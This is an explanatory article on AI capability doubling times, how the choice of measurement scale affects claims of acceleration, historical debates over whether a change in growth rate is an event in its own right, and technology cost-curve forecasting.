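# How fast AI capabilities improve: doubling times, acceleration, and whether a change of pace is a historical event

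## What is a doubling time, and when is progress accelerating?

The pace of AI progress is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities. Researchers often express it as a doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double while it grows at a constant percentage rate. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

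Acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress, and that rate depends on the scale used to measure it. The same series can speed up in hours, hold steady in doublings and slow down in another unit, and all three descriptions can be correct. Shorter doubling times for later models look like acceleration, but they may not be acceleration on every scale. Simple algebra shows why and identifies the claims that do not depend on the unit.

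### Level, rate and change of rate

The level of a capability is how much the best system can do on a given date. Its rate of change is how much that level rises per month or year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. A new record by itself shows only that the level has risen. Estimating the rate requires two dated measurements, and estimating a change in the rate requires at least three. Measurement errors affect the estimate of the rate more than that of the level, and the estimate of acceleration most of all.

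Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, illustrates the difficulty. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, above the earlier trend line, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

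Most estimates of a level start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The frontier is the best result any model has achieved by a given date. Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a benchmark that researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

Even measuring the frontier requires choosing which data points to use. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes a model in its default series only if it outperformed every earlier release. If a company splits one improvement into five releases, that series gains five points instead of one, which alone can make progress look faster. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis on a version of the data with a value filled in for every day between records.

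### Exponential growth and the doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase per unit of time is proportional to its size. Savings at compound interest do this, and so do bacteria with unlimited food, since twice as many cells produce twice as many new ones. If x₀ is the starting size and g the growth rate, the size after time t is

x(t) = x₀ · e^(g·t)

where e is the constant 2.718… To find the doubling time T, set x(T) equal to 2·x₀. The starting size cancels, which leaves e^(g·T) = 2, and the natural logarithm of both sides gives

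T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

The doubling time doesn't depend on x₀, so going from 1 minute to 2 takes as long as going from 10 hours to 20, and one number can summarise the whole curve.

In practice nobody observes g directly. Given a measurement x₁ at time t₁ and another, x₂, at time t₂, the doubling time is

T = (t₂ − t₁) · ln 2 / ln(x₂ / x₁)

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. This is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, so one doubling took about 4.9 months (149 days). METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, because METR fits a line through all the frontier models of the period, including one later than GPT-5, while the formula uses only two.

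A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year, because 12/T doublings fit into a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 23 months |
| 196 days | 3.6x | 21 months |
| 131 days | 6.9x | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 12 months |
| 89 days | 17x | 10 months |

METR rounds its doubling time of 196 days to "7 months", but seven months is about 213 days, so the rounding lowers the yearly growth factor from 3.6 to 3.3. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a fall from 7 months to 3.5 raises growth from 3.3x a year to 10.8x. Two writers could agree on these figures and still describe the change differently, one as "twice as fast" because there are twice as many doublings per year, and the other as "more than three times as fast" because the yearly factor is more than three times as large.

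Converting a doubling time to a yearly growth rate also widens the error margin. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 4.8x to 10.6x a year.

The "rule of 70" from finance estimates a doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth. It works well for a 5% interest rate but is too inaccurate to use here. For a quantity that grows tenfold in a year, an increase of 900%, it gives 28 days, while the correct doubling time is about 110 days.

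A doubling time also requires a scale with a true zero. Ten hours is twice five hours in any unit of time, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C; in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Many AI indices also lack a true zero. When Epoch AI built a composite index of mathematical ability, it set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 150. Those anchors are conventions, so a rise from 75 to 150 would not mean that mathematical ability had doubled. The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Researchers therefore give the pace on such indices in points per year.

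### Log charts, superexponential growth and S-curves

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth hugs the bottom for most of its length and then shoots up. A logarithmic (log) chart spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so that the distance from 1 hour to 2 equals the distance from 8 to 16. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + g·t

which is a straight line with slope g. METR's well-known chart is logarithmic, as Lee notes, so a straight line on it already means exponential growth. A steeper straight line means a shorter doubling time.

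If the line on a log chart keeps bending upwards, growth is superexponential, meaning the doubling time itself gets shorter. Long forecasts depend heavily on how it shortens. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 70 months. The formula therefore reaches infinity after 70 months, which no real quantity can do, so the curve must fail before then. Suppose instead that the doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage per year. Growth is then double-exponential (the logarithm itself grows exponentially) and stays finite at every date. Epoch AI fitted the time-horizon data with a double-exponential curve and with one that reaches infinity at a finite date, as well as with straight lines, lines with a break and several gentler curves.

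The usual reason to expect time horizons to behave like this is that planning and error correction are general skills, so a system that has learned enough of both to finish tasks lasting weeks should be able to finish tasks lasting months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes this argument to many observers. It is a conjecture about how skills carry over, but Lee points out that tasks at real workplaces involve other people and shifting goals, and that these complications matter more as tasks get longer.

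Growth can also run into a limit. Bacteria use up their food, and the curve flattens into an S. The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function,

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the date at which the quantity reaches half of K. At any level x the growth rate is r·(1 − x/K). When the quantity stands at a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, and with noisy data that is very hard to distinguish from plain exponential growth. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

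Benchmark scores have to flatten, since nobody can score above 100%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4% (random guessing gives 25%), GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%, according to Lee. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. The small gain after GPT-4 reflects this ceiling rather than a near halt in progress, since METR's estimates rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to more than three hours for GPT-5.

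### Why acceleration depends on the scale

If the longest task an AI system can complete grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals, we can describe that growth in two other ways. We can count doublings, or we can count how many pieces somebody must cut a 40-hour job into so that the system can complete each one.

| Time | Task length in hours | Doublings since the start | Pieces in a 40-hour job |
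|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| After one interval | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| After two intervals | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| After three intervals | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. Measured in doublings, the pace is constant. A manager who counts handovers saves 20, then 10, then 5, and would report that progress is slowing. All three columns contain the same information and rank the systems in the same order.

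The choice between minutes and doublings also affects comparisons of real models. METR estimates time horizons of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, the gain from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 199, which is larger than all the progress AI had made up to o3. Measured in doublings, it is 1.4, compared with 5.1 from GPT-4 to o3. Few people who used these models would say that AI got better by more between o3 and Opus 4.5 than it had in all the time before.

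The chain rule of calculus shows where the disagreement comes from. Let x be the level on one scale and y = f(x) the level on another, where f is smooth and always rising, so that a better system is better on both. The rate of change on the new scale is

dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt

and differentiating once more gives the acceleration:

d²y/dt² = f′(x) · d²x/dt² + f″(x) · (dx/dt)²

The first term carries over the acceleration on the old scale. The second is the curvature of f multiplied by the square of the speed, so it does not involve any change of pace. It can cancel or outweigh the first term, depending on f. For exponential growth in hours and f = ln, the first term is g² and the second is −g², so they sum to zero, as in the steady column of the table.

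A choice of scale can create or remove gradual curvature, and some scale will straighten any smooth rising curve. For example, if we label each level of capability with the date when the frontier reached it, AI always advances by exactly one year per year, however quickly its abilities grow.

Claims about acceleration can be meaningful, since whether the doubling time of a quantity in hours is getting shorter is a question with a true answer. But the algebra shows that a shortening doubling time does not by itself justify saying "AI is accelerating" with no scale attached. Anyone who makes that broader claim needs a reason to care about hours, doublings, or index points. For ordinary benchmarks, such a reason is often missing. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* observes that a 10-point gain early on may reflect very different real progress from a 10-point gain later, because the designer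 may have included many tasks of the same difficulty. The essay is less concerned about measures that directly estimate real-world quantities, and it advises checking the units first.

### What survives at a sharp break

A break is a date at which the slope of a trend changes. Suppose the level is the same immediately before and after that date, and only the speed changes. In the formula for dy/dt, the factor f′(x) then has the same value on both sides, because it depends on the level alone. Divide the slope just after the break by the slope just before it and the factor cancels:

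(dy/dt after) / (dy/dt before) = (dx/dt after) / (dx/dt before)

The ratio of the slopes just before and just after a sharp break is therefore the same on every smooth, rising scale, so no such scale can remove the break.

This protection applies only at the break. For example, a system's task length might double every 7 months until it reaches 1 hour, and every 3.5 months after that. The table compares the slopes at the break with the total gains in the year before and the year after.

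| Scale | Slope just before and just after, per year | Ratio | Gain in the year before and the year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 1.7 and 3.4 | 2 | 1.7 and 3.4 | 2 |
| Hours | 1.2 and 2.4 | 2 | 0.7 and 9.8 | 14 |
| Pieces saved in a 40-hour job | 48 and 95 | 2 | 91 and 36 | 0.4 |

Measured over two years, the same event is a doubling of the pace, a fourteenfold speed-up in hours, or a slowdown by more than half in pieces. With one month on each side, the ratios in hours and in pieces are 2.3 and 1.7, both close to 2. But a month contains few new models, often none at the frontier, so a slope estimated from it is mostly noise. A stable estimate requires long windows, and over long windows the result depends heavily on the choice of scale.

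METR's November 2026 finding about Anthropic is a ratio of this long-window kind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported METR's other wording, that the company had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the two years before it. That compares an interval high on the scale with one lower down, so it holds for AECI points but might not hold for another measure of the same models. If the earlier scores ran along a straight line, though, the ratio still shows that the line no longer predicts the next score.

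The argument also requires a smooth scale. A test suite that combines a set of easy tasks with a set of hard ones may have a kink in its scale where the two sets meet, and steady progress past that point will then look like a change of pace. The level must also be continuous. In three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep, but it also started with a jump in performance. After a jump, f′(x) is evaluated at a different level, so it no longer cancels exactly.

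Epoch AI found that several smooth curves also fit well on any single measure. The data so far do not settle whether the trend changed suddenly or gradually, and only a sudden change would have a ratio of new slope to old that is the same on every smooth scale.

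## Can a change of pace be a historical event in its own right?

People who agree that a trend has broken can still disagree about whether the break is itself an event. One view is that inventors and workers make particular advances, and the growth rate only summarizes them. On this view, the steam engine and the spinning machine are events, while "growth sped up" describes their combined result, much as a rise in average height describes the people of a country. The other view is that a shift to a new rate is an event like a war or a change of government, with its own date, causes and effects.

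On both views, a steady exponential has no special moment, because every doubling takes the same amount of time. The "elbow" where growth seems to take off on a chart with a linear scale moves when the chart is extended. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* therefore treats exponential growth as the normal rate for judging whether an economy is stagnating.

### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal power

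In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to measure the pace of history. He proposed coal output as the gauge because nineteenth-century society already measured its progress that way. He estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is a 64-fold increase. Part of the increase came from better engines, which by his estimate got three to four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840. Without that gain, the increase is 16- to 21-fold, so the tonnage doubled about every 14 or 15 years.

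If we count in doublings, a quantity that doubles every ten years isn't accelerating. To support a law of acceleration, Adams needed slower doublings in earlier centuries, but he had no data for them. He suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and admitted that the choice was free. His steamship figures have a similar weakness, because they assume the trend they should test. He took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835, which gave him 234 horsepower for that year.

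Adams fits neither view neatly. He wrote that "a mere phase interrupts no growth", and he traced one continuous law back from the steam engine to the stone arrowhead. Yet he believed that nothing so revolutionary had happened since the year 300, and that one more generation of the same growth would force human thought into a new phase. For Adams, a historical turning point did not require a change of rate, because growth at an unchanged rate could carry a society past the level its people could cope with.

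Adams wrongly predicted that Americans living in 2000 would control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power of 1900 by 1,024, but world energy use grew far less than that during the twentieth century.

### Acceleration as an experience

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck looked for acceleration in what people expected rather than in what they produced. In *Futures Past* (1979) he contrasted a society's "space of experience", what it has learned from the past, with its "horizon of expectation". A farmer whose grandchildren will work the same land with the same tools can use past experience to predict their lives. Koselleck argued that expectations diverged from experience in Europe between roughly 1750 and 1850, when people began to expect a future unlike anything before it. He also distinguished this modern sense of acceleration from an older Christian belief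 that God would shorten time itself before the end of the world. Modern Europeans thought instead that humans were causing more to happen in the same number of years.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa divided the subject further in *Social Acceleration* (2005), into three kinds of acceleration: in technology, in social change (how often people switch jobs, partners or beliefs) and in the pace of life. He asked why people feel they have less free time when faster machines should give them more. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter but a person writes three times as many, correspondence takes 1.5 times as long. Rosa argued that the three kinds of acceleration reinforce each other, because people who are short of time want faster machines, and the machines change how they live, which leaves them short of time again.

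If Rosa is right, the shortage of time comes from the whole pattern, and a list of inventions would not explain it. This is an argument for treating a change of pace as a historical event. But neither writer measured a rate, so their work cannot show how much the pace changed, and a feeling of acceleration is weak evidence that the pace did increase. Adams remarked that people in every age have complained of being hurried.

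### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson put numbers on the event view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which studies world product, the market value of everything humanity produces, over two million years. Most of his 54 data points are population estimates, converted into output by assuming that people lived near subsistence. His preferred model in the May 2000 revision describes this history as three periods, or modes, of exponential growth.

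| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Growth in world product due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 590-fold |

Farming economies grew about 250 times faster than hunting economies, and industrial economies grew about 140 times faster than farming ones. Hanson interprets this to mean that the transitions to farming and industry changed the long-run growth rate, while thousands of other inventions had little effect on it.

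The date of 2020 for industry looks odd because the model blends the old and new modes at a speed that Hanson estimated from the data, and the blend between farming and industry came out very slow. He defined dominance as the point where the new mode contributes more than the old, and when he wrote, the world economy was still doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3. His alternative model adds four exponentials together. It has the same number of free parameters and an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it gives doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and its last two modes begin to dominate in 1730 and 1903. Two models that fit the data almost equally well therefore give different numbers of transitions and different dates for the latest one.

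Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. In his preferred model, at least, the new growth rate was easier to estimate than the date of the transition. The doubling time for industry came out nearly the same (6.4 years), but the transition came out around 2060. That model predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while the sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold.

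The total of several exponentials can undergo a real, large and lasting change of pace even if each part keeps growing at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector of 100 units doubles every 100 years and a new sector of 1 unit doubles every 10. The doubling time of their total is 92 years at the start, but falls to 38 years by year 50 and 12 years by year 100. The new sector overtakes the old in year 74, but no particular event happens then.

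Hanson found a possible example in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. If journals represent the new mode, it was growing at this rate long before the economy as a whole was. He called this evidence weak because it rests on a rough match of dates and doubling times.

He projected from the same ratios that another growth mode would double the economy every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The projection rests on three earlier jumps, one of which is measured by comparing the growth of human hunting societies with the growth of animal brains.

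### One accelerating curve

Other economists see no separate modes. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed that population and technology had driven each other throughout history. More people have more ideas, and an idea is "nonrival", which means that one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The growth rate should then rise with the size of the population. Writing y for the size of the economy or population, s for a constant and B for the strength of the effect, this gives

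growth rate = s · y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, growth is hyperbolic, and solving the equation gives

y = (s · B · (t* − t))^(−1/B)

where t* is a date at which y becomes infinite. For y to double, the time left until t* must shrink by a factor of 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With B equal to 1, every doubling takes half as long as the last. This is the kind of superexponential growth whose doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into a finite time.

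In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to world population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. Kremer estimated B at 1.22, using data that went back a million years.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the model, so that an epidemic could delay an invention and everything that followed from it. He estimated B at 0.55 from output figures since 10,000 BCE, which means each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier data. On his chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line.

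If this is right, the Industrial Revolution was a change of pace without a separate cause, because the size of the world economy already implied the faster growth. The statistical fit is better evidence for this than the straight line on the chart, since some choice of axes will straighten any smooth rising curve. Roodman's horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the years left until 2050, which gives recent years more space than earlier ones.

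The fitted model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, but he concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. The date is sensitive to the data used. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit, made in 2000, reached infinity in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gets a date between 1700 and 2000 by extrapolating from growth between about 0 and 500 CE, and one around 2100 from growth between 500 and 1000 CE.

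Recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts. In the version without shocks, an explosion in 2047 would imply growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world economy grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period. A chart in Slate Star Codex's *1960* shows doubling times falling towards zero in the early twenty-first century, and in the essay's subtitle the singularity is "cancelled" in 1960. In an article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman answered that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, but said this one could be different.

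The theory is also disputed. Roodman argued that economists get steady growth only by assuming it, because if every input to production depends on output, growth stays constant only when the effects balance exactly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes nearly the opposite objection to models of explosive growth driven by AI, which return to ordinary finite growth if returns to accumulated capital are even slightly too low. Determining which case describes the world requires data as well as theory.

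### How much can the early data show?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he fitted the growth-rate equation to population data up to 1700, the interval for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential and hyperbolic growth. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this rise was part of an older trend; a one-off transition fits at least as well.

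Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, showed in the discussion below the post that a single population estimate can determine whether growth appears to have accelerated. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But suppose the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500. The same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible, so the figures no longer imply an acceleration.

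Christiano nevertheless disagreed with Garfinkel's conclusion, arguing that if the ancient figures are worthless, they cannot count against continuous acceleration either. He thought a single accelerating curve was simpler than three exponentials, which need more parameters, and said three exponentials fit the better data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel replied that a messy transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of clean exponentials.

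In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that rejecting Kremer's original claim that B is about 1 does not rule out smaller positive values, which also lead to infinity. But when fitted only to data up to 1700, his model gave about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820. That result is mildly surprising but far from a refutation, and Roodman accepted that episodes of growth might describe the record better than a smooth curve.

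The rate of growth clearly changed with the Industrial Revolution, but this evidence doesn't show whether the change broke an old trend or continued one. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues from this uncertainty that if growth has sped up greatly in the past and economists don't know why, they should give some probability to its happening again.

### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

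Historians still disagree about whether Britain saw a sharp break between 1760 and 1830, even though its records are much better than those of the ancient world. In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described a British "take-off" that lasted only from 1783 to 1802. Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that national output grew about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley challenged this picture in the 1980s. They argued that older indices gave too much weight to cotton and iron, the industries that grew fastest. An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by size, so an industry that makes up 2% of output and grows 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to the total. In a joint 1992 restatement, they estimated that the economy grew about 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.4% in 1780–1801 and 1.9% in 1801–31. Even in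 the last period, output per person grew only about half a percent a year.

These figures still show a change of pace, though not a sudden take-off. At 0.6% a year output doubles in about 116 years, and at 1.9% in about 37. The growth rate tripled within two generations, partly because population grew faster, and it never fell back close to the old rate for long. Crafts and Harley also agreed that British workers left farming unusually early, so society changed more abruptly than total output did.

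Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson criticised their use of national averages in 1992, arguing that such averages hide rapid change in particular regions, in the organisation of work and in the employment of women and children. In 1997 Peter Temin tested how broad the change was. He reasoned that if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had advanced, Britain should have imported other manufactured goods, but it exported many of them. Harley and Crafts answered with a simulation in which Britain exported such goods to pay for imported food, even though their makers had become little more productive. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many industries took part in the growth, and less about whether growth rose.

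Hanson's model supports the view that the change was gradual. In the December 2000 version, he described the industrial transition as smoother than the move from hunting to farming, because industry complemented farming, while farming had replaced hunting.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to identify than its pace. Garfinkel listed ways in which industrial economies differ from earlier ones, including their energy sources, transport, education, finance and organised research. Christiano objected that such a list makes a single transition harder to explain, since one must also explain why so many things changed together. Garfinkel pointed to the economic historian Robert Allen, who links several of these changes. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Manufacturing and trade also encouraged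 literacy and arithmetic, and growth eventually came to depend on invention rather than trade. If Allen is right, this chain of changes caused the faster growth, rather than any single machine. But much of the acceleration came before coal mattered greatly, so the chain better explains why growth kept rising than why it first rose.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what a new change of pace would look like while it was under way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles output in under four years. He pointed out that fast progress in computing need not cause this, because people still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

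In his analysis, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers or producers can replace one thing with another as prices change. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce, and the slow sectors hold the economy back. If it is above 1, cheap information takes a growing share and growth speeds up. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25 and technology improves capital by 10% a year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, as in the two-sector example.

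Nordhaus derived one test from consumer demand and six from production, and applied them to American data that ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Expected before a singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Average of 1.3% a year since 1949, with a slight decline | Negative |
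| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Ratio fell slightly | Negative |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
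| Wages grow ever faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative. For the two positive ones, Nordhaus calculated when the trend would reach the level at which growth takes off in his model. Capital's share of income would get there around 2100, and the share of information capital more than a century after he wrote. He also warned that nobody understood well why capital's share was rising, and some economists attributed much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

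Poor measurement could also hide a real acceleration. Hal Varian, the chief economist at Google, argued that official statistics missed much of what Silicon Valley produced, such as free services on smartphones. Such errors would most affect the tests of productivity and wages. They hardly affect the two tests with positive results, which use shares of money values, and even those results imply that a singularity is many decades away.

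The results describe the economy before large language models, so they cannot show whether the pace has changed since. They remain useful as a list of the effects that a broad change of pace should have outside the computer industry.

### Four criteria for an event

These disputes suggest that a change of pace should count as an event only if it can be dated, lasts, is broad, and has consequences that the individual inventions do not explain.

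Defenders of the event view accept that a change of pace must be datable to count as an event, but they cannot demand a precise year. A reasonable standard compares the length of the transition with the old doubling time. A century and a half is only a sixth of a doubling at Hanson's farming rate, so by this standard the Industrial Revolution has a date even on Crafts and Harley's figures. Those who treat pace as a summary can also accept the condition, and point out that Hanson's two models place the same change in different centuries. A smooth hyperbolic curve does not meet the condition, because its growth rate is always changing and no period stands out.

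Nobody in these debates has much reason to deny that the change must last, since a spurt that fades is a fluctuation. Hanson's data contain swings of 500 to 1,500 years that his modes do not explain, so a temporary rise can outlast several generations. A new rate becomes convincing after several doublings, when ordinary noise can no longer account for the gain, so an event is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

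Both sides care about breadth but measure it differently. Hanson and Nordhaus look at the whole economy, so rapid growth in one industry counts only once it raises the total. Berg and Hudson would count deep change in a few regions. Adams used one commodity to stand for everything, which makes it easy to mistake a boom in one industry for a historical change. Records of particular technologies have the same limitation.

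The pace of change can have effects of its own, which the summary view denies. On that view, every effect of growth comes from some particular machine or method, so the rate adds nothing to the explanation once those are listed. But suppose the same inventions arrived in the same order, three times more slowly. A trade that would have disappeared over twenty years, with many workers losing their livelihoods in mid-career, would now take sixty, long enough for most of them to retire and for few young people to replace them. Since the inventions are the same, the difference must come from the pace. Koselleck's gap between experience and expectation also depends on pace, because it opens only when the world changes noticeably within a lifetime.

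The thought experiment shows that pace can have its own effects, but not that a change of pace has a separate cause. The faster rate comes from a fast sector outgrowing a slow one in Hanson's sum of exponentials, and from the size of the economy in Roodman's model. Allen's chain of wages, coal and literacy comes closest to a separate cause, but it applies to one country in one period. Someone who holds the summary view could therefore accept that the Industrial Revolution meets all four conditions and still maintain that its causes lay in particular places, prices and machines.

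## How often has the pace of other technologies changed?

The history of world output contains only two or three possible changes of growth mode. Individual technologies offer many more cases, because companies, agencies and historians have recorded what it cost each year to make a transistor, a solar panel or a kilogram of plastic. We can use these records to study how often a technology's rate of improvement changes and whether the new rate lasts.

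### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years later he forecast a slower pace. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give it as a doubling every two years, while Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives 18 months. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

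c(t) = c₀ · e^(−r·t)

Here c₀ is the starting cost and r the yearly rate of decline, so the cost halves every 0.693/r years.

Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft. He related cost to x, the total number of units ever made:

c = B · x^(−w)

B and w are constants that differ between technologies. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% every time total production doubles. Wright attributed the fall to workers learning as they build. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only the cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, not the invention of better aircraft.

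The two laws imply different causes, but they are hard to tell apart. If total production grows exponentially at a rate g, substituting x = x₀·e^(g·t) into Wright's formula gives Moore's, with r = w·g. Suppose w is 0.32 and total production doubles every four years. The cost then falls 20% every four years. If manufacturers expand so that total production doubles every two years, the same fall takes two years. This change would appear as a break in a chart of cost against time, but not in a chart of cost against total production. Whether the pace has changed can therefore depend on the choice of horizontal axis as well as the vertical one.

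### Forecasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules, including Moore's and Wright's, on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted each rule to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. One rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains why the two main laws did about equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight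 advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

Forecasts that assumed constant rates would have been much worse if most technologies had often sped up or slowed down sharply. But the forecasts were still far from exact, and their errors grew with time. To tell whether those errors came from changes of pace, we need to know how much error a steady process would produce.

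### How far does a steady trend wander?

Farmer and Lafond modelled progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) − r + shock

Each year the logarithm falls by r, but a random shock with standard deviation σ also pushes it up or down. Nothing pulls the cost back to its old trend line the next year, so the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates r from the last n yearly changes and then looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

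σ² · (τ + τ²/n)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from past shocks, which distort the forecaster's estimate of r, and the forecast multiplies that error by τ.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated r at 0.10 and σ at 0.15, which means that costs fell about 10% a year, with typical shocks of 15%. Over a decade, shocks of this size shift the measured average rate by about 0.15/√10, or 4.7 percentage points a year. The difference between two successive decades has a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Even if the underlying rate never changed, the measured rates of two successive decades would therefore differ by at least 6.7 points about one time in three. The measured rate could, for example, double from 6.7% a year in one decade to 13.4% in the next.

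Actual costs vary more than this because good years tend to follow good years. With Farmer and Lafond's estimate of that tendency, the standard deviation between decades rises to about 9 points. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, so a fast trend isn't necessarily easier to distinguish from noise.

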